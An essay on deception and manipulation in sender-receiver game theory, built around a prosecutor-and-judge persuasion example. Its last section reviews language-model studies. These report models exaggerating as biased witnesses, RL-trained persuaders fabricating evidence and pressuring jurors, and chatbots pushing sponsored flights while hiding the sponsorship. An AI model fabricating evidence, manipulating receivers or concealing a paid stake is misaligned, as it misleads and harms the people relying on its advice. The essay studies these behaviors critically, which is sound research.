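Crawford argues that equilibrium analysis can't explain why systematic deception so often succeeds. Before D-Day, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais, then landed in Normandy. In a simplified model where the two sides have opposed interests, the Germans should have ignored the fake army. Crawford explains why they didn't by assuming that many people reason only a few steps ahead. If most players reason this way, even a fully sophisticated receiver can be fooled, because she can't tell whether she faces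 a sophisticated sender.

Both senses of deception are useful because they describe errors with different remedies. A credulous investor would benefit from learning how analysts exaggerate. The buyer of the lemon already knows how sellers behave, so only information about the car itself would help her.

Eilat and Neeman (2023) offer another equilibrium-based standard in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*. A sender deceives if he departs from his equilibrium strategy and so gives the receiver a different belief from the one she should have had. In their example, the favorable state has probability 1/3. The receiver acts if she thinks its probability is at least 1/2, and the sender gains 1 whenever she acts. Deceiving her lowers his payoff by an amount proportional to the change in her belief.

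If the penalty for raising the receiver's belief from 0 to 1 is 1, the sender can credibly reveal the state, because a false message would lose him as much as it gains. If the penalty is twice as high, he can also sustain the rule he would choose under full commitment, sending the favorable message always in the favorable state and half the time in the other. Departing from this rule would raise the receiver's belief only from 0 to 1/2, but he would still lose 1, which cancels his gain.

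The second rule, like the prosecutor's investigation, gets the sender the outcome he wants twice as often as full disclosure does, and leaves the receiver no better off than with no information. Under the first rule, she is always right. A stronger aversion to this kind of deception can therefore harm her, because it makes the sender follow his rule more closely without making the rule more truthful.

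### Should lying and deceiving carry separate penalties?

*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) builds on Sobel's distinction by giving the sender separate costs for lying and deceiving. The model assumes that the available language is imperfect. For instance, a job applicant knows his ability, but an accurate report of his grades reflects both ability and luck. His lying cost grows with the gap between his reported and real grades, and his deception cost grows with the gap between his ability and the employer's estimate of it.

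The table works out their equations for a case in which ability and luck vary equally. Exaggeration is in standard deviations of ability.

| Weight on lying | Weight on deception | Average exaggeration | Share of the variation in ability that the employer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 85% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.14 | 62% |

With only a lying cost, every applicant exaggerates his grades by the same amount. The employer can subtract that amount, but she still can't separate ability from luck. A deception cost leads unlucky applicants to exaggerate more and lucky ones less, so their reports match ability more closely. The employer then relies more on the reports, which makes exaggeration more rewarding, but she can still predict and subtract the average exaggeration. A higher lying cost moves reports back toward applicants' actual grades, which partly reflect luck.

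Bertomeu and Cheynel find that the most efficient way to approach full revelation is to penalize deception heavily while tolerating some lying. This policy is harder to enforce than a ban on false statements. An inspector can check a reported grade against a transcript, but to penalize deception she has to establish what the applicant knew about his ability and what the employer came to believe.

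## Is persuasion under commitment a form of manipulation?

The prosecutor who commits to an investigation hides nothing from the judge. He tells her that it will label every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones "guilty", and he shows her each result. She convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, knowing that half of those she convicts are innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe their sender as choosing information "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit", but they use the word in passing and don't ask whether he does anything wrong.

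### Judging the report and judging the choice

When an innocent defendant gets a "guilty" report, the report isn't a lie, provided that both parties understand it as the result of an investigation with a known error rate. Even if they took it to mean that the defendant is guilty, the prosecutor wouldn't believe it to be false, because he learns no more than the judge does. For the same reason, he doesn't deceive her under the traditional definition, which requires him to know or believe that the belief he causes is false.

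The prosecutor deceives the judge by Skyrms's definition. The report raises the probability she assigns to guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, although the defendant is innocent. The prosecutor gets a conviction that he wouldn't get if she knew the truth, and she gets the verdict wrong. The report is also strongly deceptive by Sobel's definition, because the other possible report would have made her certain that the defendant was innocent.

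But the sender in Sobel's model knows the state and picks the message. The prosecutor picks only the investigation, without knowing the state and before anyone knows what the investigation will find. The judge learns nothing about the defendant from this choice, so until she sees the result, she puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 whichever investigation he picks. Sobel holds that a sender can't deceive a receiver whose beliefs don't depend on what the sender does, so the choice of investigation isn't deceptive in itself.

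| Test | A "guilty" report on an innocent defendant | The choice of investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Not a lie: it states the result | Not a lie: he announces the true error rate |
| Traditional definition of deception | Not deceptive: he doesn't know that the defendant is innocent | Not deceptive |
| Skyrms | Deceptive: the probability of guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.5 | Not deceptive: the probability stays at 0.3 |
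| Fallis and Lewis (2019) | Deceptive: the Brier score worsens from 0.18 to 0.50 | Not deceptive: the average score improves from 0.42 to 0.30 |
| Sobel | Strongly deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani | Not deceptive: 0.5 is the correct belief given the rule | Not deceptive |
| Judge's loss compared with no evidence | 1 | 0 on average |
| Judge's loss compared with full disclosure | 1 | 0.3 on average |

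Out of 100 defendants, the investigation moves the judge's beliefs away from the truth about 30 and toward it about the other 70. So the report can count as deceptive even though the investigation makes her beliefs more accurate on average.

Judging each report on its own counts too much as deception. Suppose a hospital's screening test detects every case of a disease but also flags some healthy patients. A false alarm moves the doctor's belief away from the truth, and a negative result would have shown that the patient is healthy, so the false alarm is strongly deceptive by Sobel's formula. Yet few people would say that the hospital deceives its doctors. Skyrms's definition handles this case better because it requires the sender to benefit, and the hospital gains nothing from a false alarm.

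Judging the prosecutor only by his choice of investigation is too lenient. A shopkeeper might set his scale to add weight for three in seven customers, picked at random. He doesn't know whom he will overcharge, and his choice of setting tells no customer anything about the weight of her own fruit, but he is still cheating people. The prosecutor's ignorance of the result is therefore no defense. His defense, if he has one, is that the judge knows how the investigation was designed, while the shopkeeper's customers don't know how the scale was set.

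So we have to ask why the prosecutor chose these errors and how they affect the judge. Philosophers discuss both questions when they try to define manipulation.

### Bypassing reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018; revised by Robert Noggle, March 2026) distinguishes which kinds of influence are manipulative from what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation*, also separates the two questions, arguing that a manipulative act can be good, as when a doctor manipulates a patient to protect her health. Whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge therefore doesn't settle whether the prosecutor wrongs her.

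Most philosophers agree that manipulation is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. One common view is that it bypasses reason, the way people imagine subliminal advertising does. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, objects that this view covers far too much, since smiling at a clerk or dressing well for a job interview also influences people without giving them reasons. The view also doesn't cover the prosecutor, whose investigation works only because the judge reasons about it.

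A popular version of this view equates manipulation with hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Radim Bělohrad thinks instead that the manipulator's intentions must be hidden. The judge knows the prosecutor's method and motive, so the prosecutor isn't a manipulator by either standard.

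The prosecutor's openness doesn't by itself rule out manipulation, because Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, gives good reasons to doubt that manipulation has to be hidden. For example, a mother may get her way over a trifle by reminding her daughter of the hardships of raising her, even though the daughter sees exactly what she is doing. Some patients also respond to a placebo after their doctor has told them that it is one. But the judge differs from the daughter in responding to the evidence exactly as much as it warrants, while she gives in to guilt that she knows is no good reason to comply.

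Other philosophers say that manipulation makes people worse at responding to their reasons. Massimo Renzo's account comes closest to describing the prosecutor. In Renzo's view, a manipulator exploits his target's reasoning rather than switching it off, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. The prosecutor certainly exploits the judge's reasoning, but it is less clear that he makes her fail in either way. If the investigation leads her to convict an innocent defendant, his innocence was a reason to acquit. Given her evidence, though, convicting is as reasonable as acquitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a general problem for such accounts, because there are many notions of a reason and their defenders have to say which one matters.

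Renzo's account also needs a baseline for judging interference. The prosecutor interferes with the judge's efforts to reach the right verdict if we compare his investigation with a perfect one, but not if we compare it with no investigation, which would lead her to make just as many mistakes, though of a different kind.

### Trickery and pressure

A second group of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. On these accounts, manipulation can give people faulty beliefs, as deception does, but also faulty emotions, reasons or a faulty sense of what deserves attention. Claudia Mills says that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Iago does this to Othello, but the prosecutor doesn't do it to the judge. After a "guilty" report, he and the judge both put the probability of guilt at 0.5, so he hasn't led her to a belief that he doesn't share.

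Mills adds that a manipulator cares about reasons only as levers, and that a bad reason may work as well as a good one. The prosecutor does treat evidence as a lever, but a bad reason wouldn't work on this judge, because she would acquit everybody if he raised the error rate above 3/7.

Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville define deception as covert manipulation. On their view, the prosecutor can't be deceiving the judge, because his scheme is open, but he might still be manipulating her. Cohen suggests that the signs of manipulation include getting into the workings of the target's mind, steering her and giving her a part in the manipulator's own plan. These signs fit the prosecutor rather well, since he designs the whole investigation around the lowest probability at which the judge will convict.

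In his later book, Cohen gives up on a strict definition and treats manipulation as a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the features that count include a lack of transparency, getting into the target's head and exploiting her psychological weaknesses, none of which is necessary. The prosecutor would then be a borderline case. He uses the judge almost as a mechanism, but he does so openly and without relying on any weakness of hers.

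On the third common account, manipulation is a form of pressure. Nagging, emotional blackmail and peer pressure all make it unpleasant to refuse. Kamenica and Gentzkow exclude such pressure by assuming that the sender can't pay the receiver or otherwise change her payoffs. The judge can acquit after any report without fearing the prosecutor's anger.

Persuasion under commitment more closely resembles manipulation that works through the target's situation. Joel Rudinow describes a malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The political scientist William Riker studied tactics of this kind, such as gerrymandering and poison-pill amendments, and called them "structuring the world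 so you can win".

The judge resembles the psychiatrist in that she sees what the prosecutor is doing and still acts as he planned, following her rule of convicting when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. But the psychiatrist has to act against her wishes because of a rule somebody else imposed on her, whereas the judge follows her own rule and expects to be right as often as before. Philosophers also disagree about whether such cases count as manipulation. Mills reserves the word for influence on what happens in the target's mind.

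### The case for the prosecutor

The best argument that the prosecutor does not manipulate the judge is that the judge knows what the prosecutor is doing. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, asks when it is wrong to persuade someone by leaving out true evidence. In his example, Anna wants to convince Bob of her view on abortion. She doesn't mention some facts of fetal development because she thinks they would lead him to the wrong conclusion. Everything she tells him is true, and she believes her conclusion. Breakey argues that she still manipulates Bob, because she controls the evidence he reasons from and he has no compelling reason to expect this.

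If Bob did expect it, the charge of manipulation would be much weaker, because he could look for information elsewhere or decide that the conversation wasn't worth having. Breakey says Anna's strategy fails a "sunlight test", since it wouldn't work if Bob understood it. The prosecutor's scheme passes this test. It works only if the judge understands it, because a judge who didn't know the prosecutor's error rate should expect the worst and acquit everyone.

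The judge also makes up her own mind and is free to ignore the evidence. Joseph Raz says that manipulation "perverts" the way a person reaches decisions, and this does not happen to the judge. The 40 defendants whom the investigation clears may also care whether they are acquitted for lack of evidence or proven innocent.

A defender can add that the prosecutor merely leaves the judge in ignorance. James Mahon distinguishes deceiving someone from keeping her in the dark by preventing her from acquiring a true belief. Thomas Carson holds that withholding information can be deception only where there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. Breakey points out that people expect salespeople and politicians to present only their own side. If a trial is the same kind of contest, the prosecutor doesn't break any understanding with the judge by being selective.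 The contest might even excuse open manipulation, since Noggle suggests that misdirection in a game isn't wrong at all, although a judge isn't normally a prosecutor's opponent.

A weaker defense is that somebody has to decide which tests to order, and any decision will favor one side. People defend nudges the same way when they say that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

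### The case against him

The prosecutor deliberately chooses an investigation that leaves the judge partly ignorant, because he benefits from her ignorance. In the model, a perfect investigation would cost him nothing extra, but it would clear 30 more people. He also makes sure that the only errors are wrongful convictions, so no guilty defendant goes free.

Breakey's definition covers Anna, who knows the facts she leaves out, but not the prosecutor, who makes sure he never learns them. He arranged not to have the evidence, though, so lacking it is a poor excuse. Breakey warns that persuasion can be wrong even when it falls outside his definition.

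The judge's freedom to ignore the evidence is also worth less than it seems. A perfect investigation would give her 30 more correct verdicts in every 100 than she would reach with no investigation, but the prosecutor's investigation adds none. She accepts his evidence only because she would be no better off ignoring it.

The outcome would be different if the judge could commit first. Suppose she announced that she would acquit everybody unless the investigation was perfect, and the prosecutor knew she would stick to it. He would then order a perfect investigation, because 30 convictions are better than none. The original outcome depends on his being able to commit when she can't, so her acceptance of it doesn't show that the arrangement is reasonable.

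This complaint is serious, but it is about fairness. A seller who charges the most that a buyer is willing to pay also keeps the whole gain from the sale, and we wouldn't normally say that he manipulates her. Renzo develops a Kantian version of the objection, on which manipulation is wrong because the manipulator uses someone's capacity to reason as a means to his own ends. The same reply works against this version, because the seller relies on the buyer's reasoning to get his price just as the prosecutor relies on the judge's reasoning to get his convictions. The prosecutor would manipulate the judge only if he used her reasoning against her interests, and by her own payoffs he doesn't.

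The innocent defendants have a stronger complaint than the judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are innocent people who are convicted, and all 30 would have gone free without an investigation. In the judge's payoff, the correct conviction of a guilty person offsets each of these wrongful convictions. The innocent defendants did not agree to that trade, and the judge's understanding of the scheme does not protect them.

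Sophie Gibert has argued that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that wrongful manipulation always infringes some other right. Whether or not she is right about manipulation in general, this is a useful way to look at the prosecutor. If innocent people have a right not to be convicted on even odds, his scheme leads the court to violate that right, and we can say so without deciding whether he manipulated anyone.

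On my reading of these arguments, "manipulation" describes the prosecutor's conduct poorly as long as he meets every condition of the model.

The prosecutor does not give the judge a false belief or exploit a weakness in her reasoning. He may still wrong her if he owes her more evidence than it takes to make her indifferent between convicting and acquitting. He also bears considerable blame for the innocent defendants she convicts.

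### Changing one condition at a time

Real persuaders rarely meet all of these conditions. The table shows what happens when one of them changes.

| Situation | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The original scheme | 60 | 70 |
| The judge wrongly believes that the error rate is 1/7, and he reports everyone as "guilty" | 100 | 30 |
| The judge counts one test as two | 76 | 54 |
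| The prosecutor has a duty to find out all he can, and obeys it | 30 | 100 |
| The judge has a test of her own that is right 80 percent of the time | 43 | 80 |

Suppose first that the prosecutor keeps the error rate at 3/7 but lets the judge believe it is 1/7. She convicts the same 60 people and gets the same 70 verdicts right, but she now thinks each person she convicts is guilty with probability 0.75, when the correct figure is 0.5. This is deception even by the narrow definition of Kartik and colleagues, because her belief no longer fits the rule he uses. It is also hidden influence and fails Breakey's sunlight test. No verdict has changed, so harm to her can't be what makes it deceptive.

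Secrecy harms a judge who trusts the prosecutor, because nothing then stops him from reporting more than 3/7 of innocent defendants as guilty. If he reports every defendant as guilty, she convicts them all and is right only 30 times in 100. A suspicious judge would avoid this harm by acquitting everyone.

Publishing the rule may not be enough if the sender also chooses who sees what. The philosopher Thomas Mitchell argues that advertisers and political campaigns can mislead people by choosing which audience sees which arguments, even when they use only rational persuasion. To know the prosecutor's full rule, a judge would need to know both the error rate of the test in front of her and how he decides what to show her.

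When the judge counts one test as two, she updates wrongly, and the prosecutor's extra convictions depend on her mistake. Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing mistakes, so his account would cover a prosecutor who submits a second copy of the test because he knows she will count it twice. If he doesn't know, he may only be careless. Marcia Baron would not excuse him so readily, since she thinks people can manipulate others by being reckless about how they get their way.

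Some failures of rationality don't help the sender. He can exploit a predictable mistake, like double counting, but random mistakes give him a reason to make his evidence clearer. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022) studies receivers whose choices are partly random and finds that, in one class of problems, the sender's best rule reveals more to a less rational receiver.

The *Brady* rule covers only evidence the prosecutor already has. If he also had a duty to find out as much as he could, announcing an error rate of 3/7 wouldn't satisfy it. A surgeon who profits from operations couldn't excuse a deliberately blurred scan by telling the patient how blurred it was, because the patient came to her for the best advice she could give. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which explains why the same selectiveness seems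 worse in a doctor than in a car salesman. Breakey notes that the terms can be unclear even for doctors. A patient may expect to hear everything he would find relevant, while the doctor sees her job as presenting the medical science.

A duty of this kind also settles which baseline to use. If the judge is entitled to the full facts, the prosecutor leaves her with 30 fewer correct verdicts in every 100 than she should have, but if she is entitled to nothing, he leaves her no worse off. It is less clear that he deceives her by breaking the duty openly, since she still has no false beliefs, and it would be simpler to say that he fails to do his job.

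The judge in the original model gets evidence only from the prosecutor. *Identification and Estimation of A Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2020) points out that persuasion has a limited effect on people who can acquire their own information. Suppose the judge can order a free test that is right 80 percent of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and the prosecutor has to design his investigation without knowing the test result. With this test alone, the judge would reach 80 correct verdicts in 100.

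The prosecutor's best investigation now divides defendants into two groups. Five in six are in a group with a 0.2 probability of guilt, and the judge convicts them only if her own test points to guilt, which happens 32 percent of the time. The rest are in a group with a 0.8 probability of guilt, and she convicts them whatever her test shows. He gets about 43 convictions per 100 defendants instead of 60. The judge is still no better off than she would be without him, but she now reaches 80 correct verdicts per 100 instead of 70.

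If the prosecutor can prevent the judge from ordering the test, she falls back to 70 correct verdicts and he gets his 60 convictions again. She still knows his error rate and reasons correctly, but she is worse off than if he had left her alone. She can ignore his evidence, but that doesn't protect her, because he has taken away the evidence she would have used instead.

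## How do language models behave when they have a stake in the advice?

The judge could protect herself because she knew what the prosecutor wanted and how he produced his reports. People who ask a chatbot for advice often know neither. Researchers have begun to give the sender's role to language models, the programs behind chatbots. In the simplest experiments, the instructions state that the model has a stake. In others, researchers train the model to change a receiver's mind or instruct the model to favor a sponsor.

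### A model as the biased witness

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the game of the expert witness who wants the award to be a little too high. In the prompt, they gave the model the true value, a number between 0 and 1. They also told it that the receiver wants to choose an action equal to that value, and that the model's own payoff is highest if the action exceeds the value by a stated bias. The model then sent one short message.

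The first run covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model faced five levels of bias and three wordings of the prompt, with 200 true values for each combination, or 12,000 requests in all. The researchers later added four newer models that reason at length before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) and some further tests, for a total of 39,569 requests.

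The table shows the first run in terms of the damages case, where 1 stands for $1 million. Information is 1 if the message reveals which of 20 equal ranges contains the loss, and 0 if it reveals nothing. The prediction is the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium.

| Bias | Information: predicted / actual | Judge's typical error: predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.53 / 0.94 | $57,000 / $41,000 |
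| $40,000 | 0.33 / 0.89 | $115,000 / $32,000 |
| $80,000 | 0.22 / 0.83 | $162,000 / $59,000 |
| $120,000 | 0.18 / 0.78 | $188,000 / $101,000 |

As the theory predicts, the models revealed less as the bias grew, but they always revealed far more than any equilibrium allows.

The models named a single figure close to the true value plus the bias, although in theory a biased witness should give a vague range. For a loss of $300,000 and a bias of $40,000, the line that the researchers fitted to the models' reports gives about $333,000.

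### Who can undo the exaggeration?

If the model gives the loss as $333,000, it is lying by Sobel's definition. As in Kartik's model, a judge who knows how much the witness adds can subtract it and still award the correct $300,000.

A credulous judge awards the full $333,000. She can't detect the exaggeration from the message alone, because an honest witness would name the same figure for a loss of $333,000. To correct for it, she needs to know the size of the bias or have a record of the witness's past figures alongside the true losses. The study's receiver had such a record, since it was a statistical program that the researchers fitted to the model's messages and the true values. The errors in the table are therefore those of a receiver that has already learned how this sender exaggerates, an advantage few chatbot users have.

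Even so, the credulous judge in effect lets the witness set the award, so her error is about $40,000. The exaggeration leaves her worse off than the truth would, but better off than in the cheap-talk equilibrium, where her error is $115,000.

The models' figures may not have been statements of fact. Nearly all the messages contained a number, and many contained little else. A bare "0.34" could be a claim about the true value or a suggestion about what to do. As a suggestion, it would be the action that maximizes the model's stated payoff.

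### Does the wording of the prompt matter?

One version of the prompt told the model to maximize its own payoff, another called it an adviser and stressed accurate and honest communication, and a third was neutral. The payoff and honesty versions differed by less than 0.04 on the information scale, and which was more informative depended on how the researchers interpreted the messages. So the models did not become more informative when told to be honest, or vague when told to maximize their own payoff.

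Llama may not have understood the game. When the researchers asked the models to state the best action for each party, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 15 times out of 15, GPT-4o 13 times, Gemini 10 times and Llama once. Llama may have been repeating the number in its prompt. Leaving Llama out hardly changes the overall result.

A more serious limit is that the stake existed only in the prompt. The models gained nothing from a higher award and had not been trained on this payoff. The prompts also don't state whether the receiver knows about the bias, although the equilibrium depends on that. If the sender expects the receiver to take the figure literally, the sender does best to name the action the sender wants, which is roughly what the models did. Their answers could therefore reflect either a habit of answering truthfully, with a small adjustment, or a sensible strategy against a credulous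 receiver. Human senders also reveal more than the equilibrium predicts, and *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) notes that human receivers tend to trust biased messages too much.

### Telling the models how many categories to use

In a further test, the researchers told all eight models how many ranges the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries lie, so the models had to work those out. With a bias of 0.04, for example, the correct boundaries are 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. As a control, they also gave the models a number that was too high by two, for which no equilibrium exists. The table shows how often a message named a range from the true equilibrium at this bias.

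| Model | Told the correct number (4) | Told an impossible number (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 45% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28% | 1% |
| The four older models | 0% | 0% |

The newer models can therefore find the equilibrium, at least sometimes, once they have the right number, but they seldom correct a wrong one. The older models never found the equilibrium at any bias. Their informative messages may partly reflect an inability to be strategically vague, so the messages don't establish that these models prefer candor.

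Following the hint could also hurt the sender. At the smallest bias, the reasoning models were close to revealing the truth until they learned the number of ranges, and then they moved to the equilibrium. In the damages case, that move raises the typical gap between the award and the amount the witness wants from $10,000 to about $58,000. The equilibrium describes the communication that remains possible when the two sides can't rely on honesty and trust, so it is a poor standard for how a model ought to advise.

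### How a decoding error reversed the result

The study's written procedure would have supported the opposite conclusion. To measure what a receiver could learn, it converted each message into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and predicted the true value from that. Embeddings capture topics well but lose the size of a number such as 0.0592. On this measure, the messages scored an average of 0.30 across the four positive biases, almost exactly the equilibrium value of 0.31, so the models would have appeared to play Crawford and Sobel's game as the theory predicts.

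The mistake was visible in the condition with no bias, where the model has no reason to hide anything. A working decoder should recover the true value almost perfectly there, but the embedding method explained only 53 percent of the variation. A decoder that reads the number explains 99 percent and raises the average score to 0.86. An even simpler method, taking the stated number at face value, gives 0.70.

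A second measure also failed. The researchers had planned to count the ranges in each model's messages, but their formula penalized extra ranges so heavily that it could never return more than two. They later corrected the formula and tested it on artificial senders whose behavior they knew.

### Is this persuasion under commitment?

In the witness game, the language model already knows the truth when it speaks and has made no commitment about what it will say. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) set out to test Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, the other main model of persuasion. They took claims from four collections of human arguments: a set of controversial claims published by Anthropic, debates from debate.org, discussions from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, and Perspectrum, which gathers claims and evidence from debating sites. One language model argued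 for each claim. Another, Llama-3.1-8B, played the receiver and rated its stance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

The table shows the average rise in the receiver's stance over 475 claims, after one message and after three rounds of conversation.

| Sender | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
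| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after training | 0.03 | 0.38 |

The last two rows show the effect of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Here the reward was the change in the receiver's stance. Training nearly doubled the small model's gain over three rounds and brought it close to that of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Some of the improvement carried over to receivers the model hadn't trained against. The small model's three-round gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 with Mistral-7B as the receiver, but only from 0.80 to 0.87 with Qwen2.5-7B.

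The gains in these figures depend as much on the receiver as on the sender. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest persuader in the study, moved Llama less than the untrained three-billion-parameter sender moved Mistral.

Cheng and You describe Kamenica and Gentzkow's model accurately, including the sender's commitment to a disclosure rule, but their experiment omits the commitment. In training, the sender's prompt contains the state, and the sender can write any message. The receiver sees the message but no rule specifying how often the sender would write it in each state. The sender is like a prosecutor who learns the truth before deciding what to say. The experiment is closer to cheap talk or, when the message contains facts that the receiver can check, to disclosure.

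Under commitment, a sender can change a rational receiver's average action but not her average belief. A stance on a seven-point scale tracks belief fairly closely, so an average rise of more than a point is hard to reconcile with a rational receiver, especially when the sender argues for the claim whether or not it is true. The gains more likely measure how far one model fails to discount another model's one-sided arguments. Many of these claims have no agreed answer, so nobody can tell whether the receiver ended up closer to the truth.

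The experiment does reproduce one pattern from the theory. Gains were generally larger when the receiver started with medium to high confidence in the claim than when it started hostile. This is weak evidence that the models were designing information, because an ordinary debater would also find hostile listeners harder to move.

Some researchers have tried to restore the disclosure rule. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) contrasts two approaches. The earlier one, Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion, includes the rule in the receiver's prompt, which comes close to commitment if the sender has to follow the rule. In the newer one, the sender explains its own rule as part of the message. Nothing guarantees that this explanation is true, so it is cheap talk.

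### Training a prosecutor

In both of these studies, the senders were mostly general-purpose models with no training in the game. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when training rewards the model for achieving the payoff. Its setup closely resembles the example of the prosecutor and the judge, with cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The sender plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Another model plays a juror, who states a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges.

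The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. The reward was the increase in the juror's probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The juror's starting probability was 0.5 for a neutral juror and 0.1 for a stubborn one.

With the stubborn juror, who started at a 0.1 probability of conviction, the smaller model raised that probability by an average of 0.49 before training (to about 0.59) and 0.86 after it (to about 0.96). Some of the rise may have been justified, because many of the cases could have contained strong evidence. But the test cases contained the same evidence before and after training, so stronger evidence can't explain the extra 0.37.

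Much of it seems to come from made-up evidence. The models invented about one piece of evidence per game before training and more than six after. They also distorted real evidence more often and pressed the juror directly to change his belief. Models trained against the neutral juror fabricated evidence in 73 percent of games, and those trained against the stubborn juror did so in almost all games. The behavior also appeared in two settings outside the training, in which the model played a seller arranging a house viewing and a nutritionist advising a patient.

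Wei and colleagues examined which tactics were associated with larger changes in belief, after adjusting for the strength of each case. Misrepresentation, pressure and false information ranked among the highest, but so did some acceptable tactics, such as logical argument. The reward didn't distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable tactics. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor couldn't have gained from misrepresentation or false information, because the law obliged him to report real results and the judge would have discounted anything else.

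To find out whether the models were lying, the researchers extracted fabricated claims and asked the models whether each one was true, given the evidence. As training went on, the fabrications became easier to recognize, yet the models became worse at recognizing them. They made even more mistakes when asked mid-trial, while still playing the prosecutor. So some of the falsehoods were probably errors that the model didn't detect, which the traditional definition of deception wouldn't cover. Birch's definition, developed for animals, fits better. Training kept the fabrications because jurors responded to them, much as natural selection kept the predatory firefly's flash, and what the sender knows doesn't matter in either case.

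Training for persuasion doesn't inevitably produce this behavior. The best balance between persuasiveness and honesty came from combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a small number of clean examples and a penalty for unacceptable tactics. Teaching a model to spot fabrications didn't reliably make it fabricate less. One weakness of the study is that the same model served as the juror and as the auditor that counted the offenses, so any falsehood too subtle for that model to detect would have persuaded the juror and also escaped the count.

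### Do simulated receivers behave like people?

A language model is a cheap receiver, but it may be persuadable in ways that people aren't. Cheng and You checked their model receiver by asking 45 people to review 149 conversations. The reviewers generally found that it changed its stance in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. However, they were judging the receiver's change of stance, and nobody tried to persuade the reviewers themselves.

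Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, recorded what people themselves believed after each message from GPT-5. About half of them barely moved. The rest shifted substantially at the start and then drifted partly back. An ordinary model with instructions to play the listener didn't reproduce these patterns. On a scale of human likeness from 0 to 100, it scored 65, compared with 80 for real people and 81 for a simulator that keeps an explicit set of linked beliefs and updates them step by step. (Another language model awarded these scores, so they aren't decisive.)

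The choice of simulator also changed which persuaders did best. A deliberately naive persuader made progress with the ordinary model but lost ground with the more structured one. This is a good reason to distrust the exact gains in both Cheng and You's study and the Old Bailey experiment. The finding about fabrication depends less on the simulator because it concerns what the sender wrote, but a more skeptical receiver might have rewarded different behavior.

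### Recommending the sponsor's flight

Companies that run chatbots can give a model a stake without special training by writing it into the standing instructions that users don't see. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues asked 23 models to act as a booking assistant whose owner earns a commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favor those airlines but didn't require it. The user wanted a recommendation, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative.

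Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. Most models changed their behavior when instructed whose interests to serve, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsor more than 90 percent of the time even when instructed to consider only the customer.

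In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But on average, the models left out the sponsorship in 65 percent of these cases and the price in 21 percent. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favorably than the one the user wanted, yet it didn't disclose the sponsorship at least 95 percent of the time.

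This resembles verifiable disclosure, except that a customer who doesn't know sponsors exist can't treat silence about them as bad news. In the witness game, an informed receiver could work out how much the models exaggerated and subtract it. Here the models concealed the sponsorship, which the customer would need to know about to see that their advice needed correcting.

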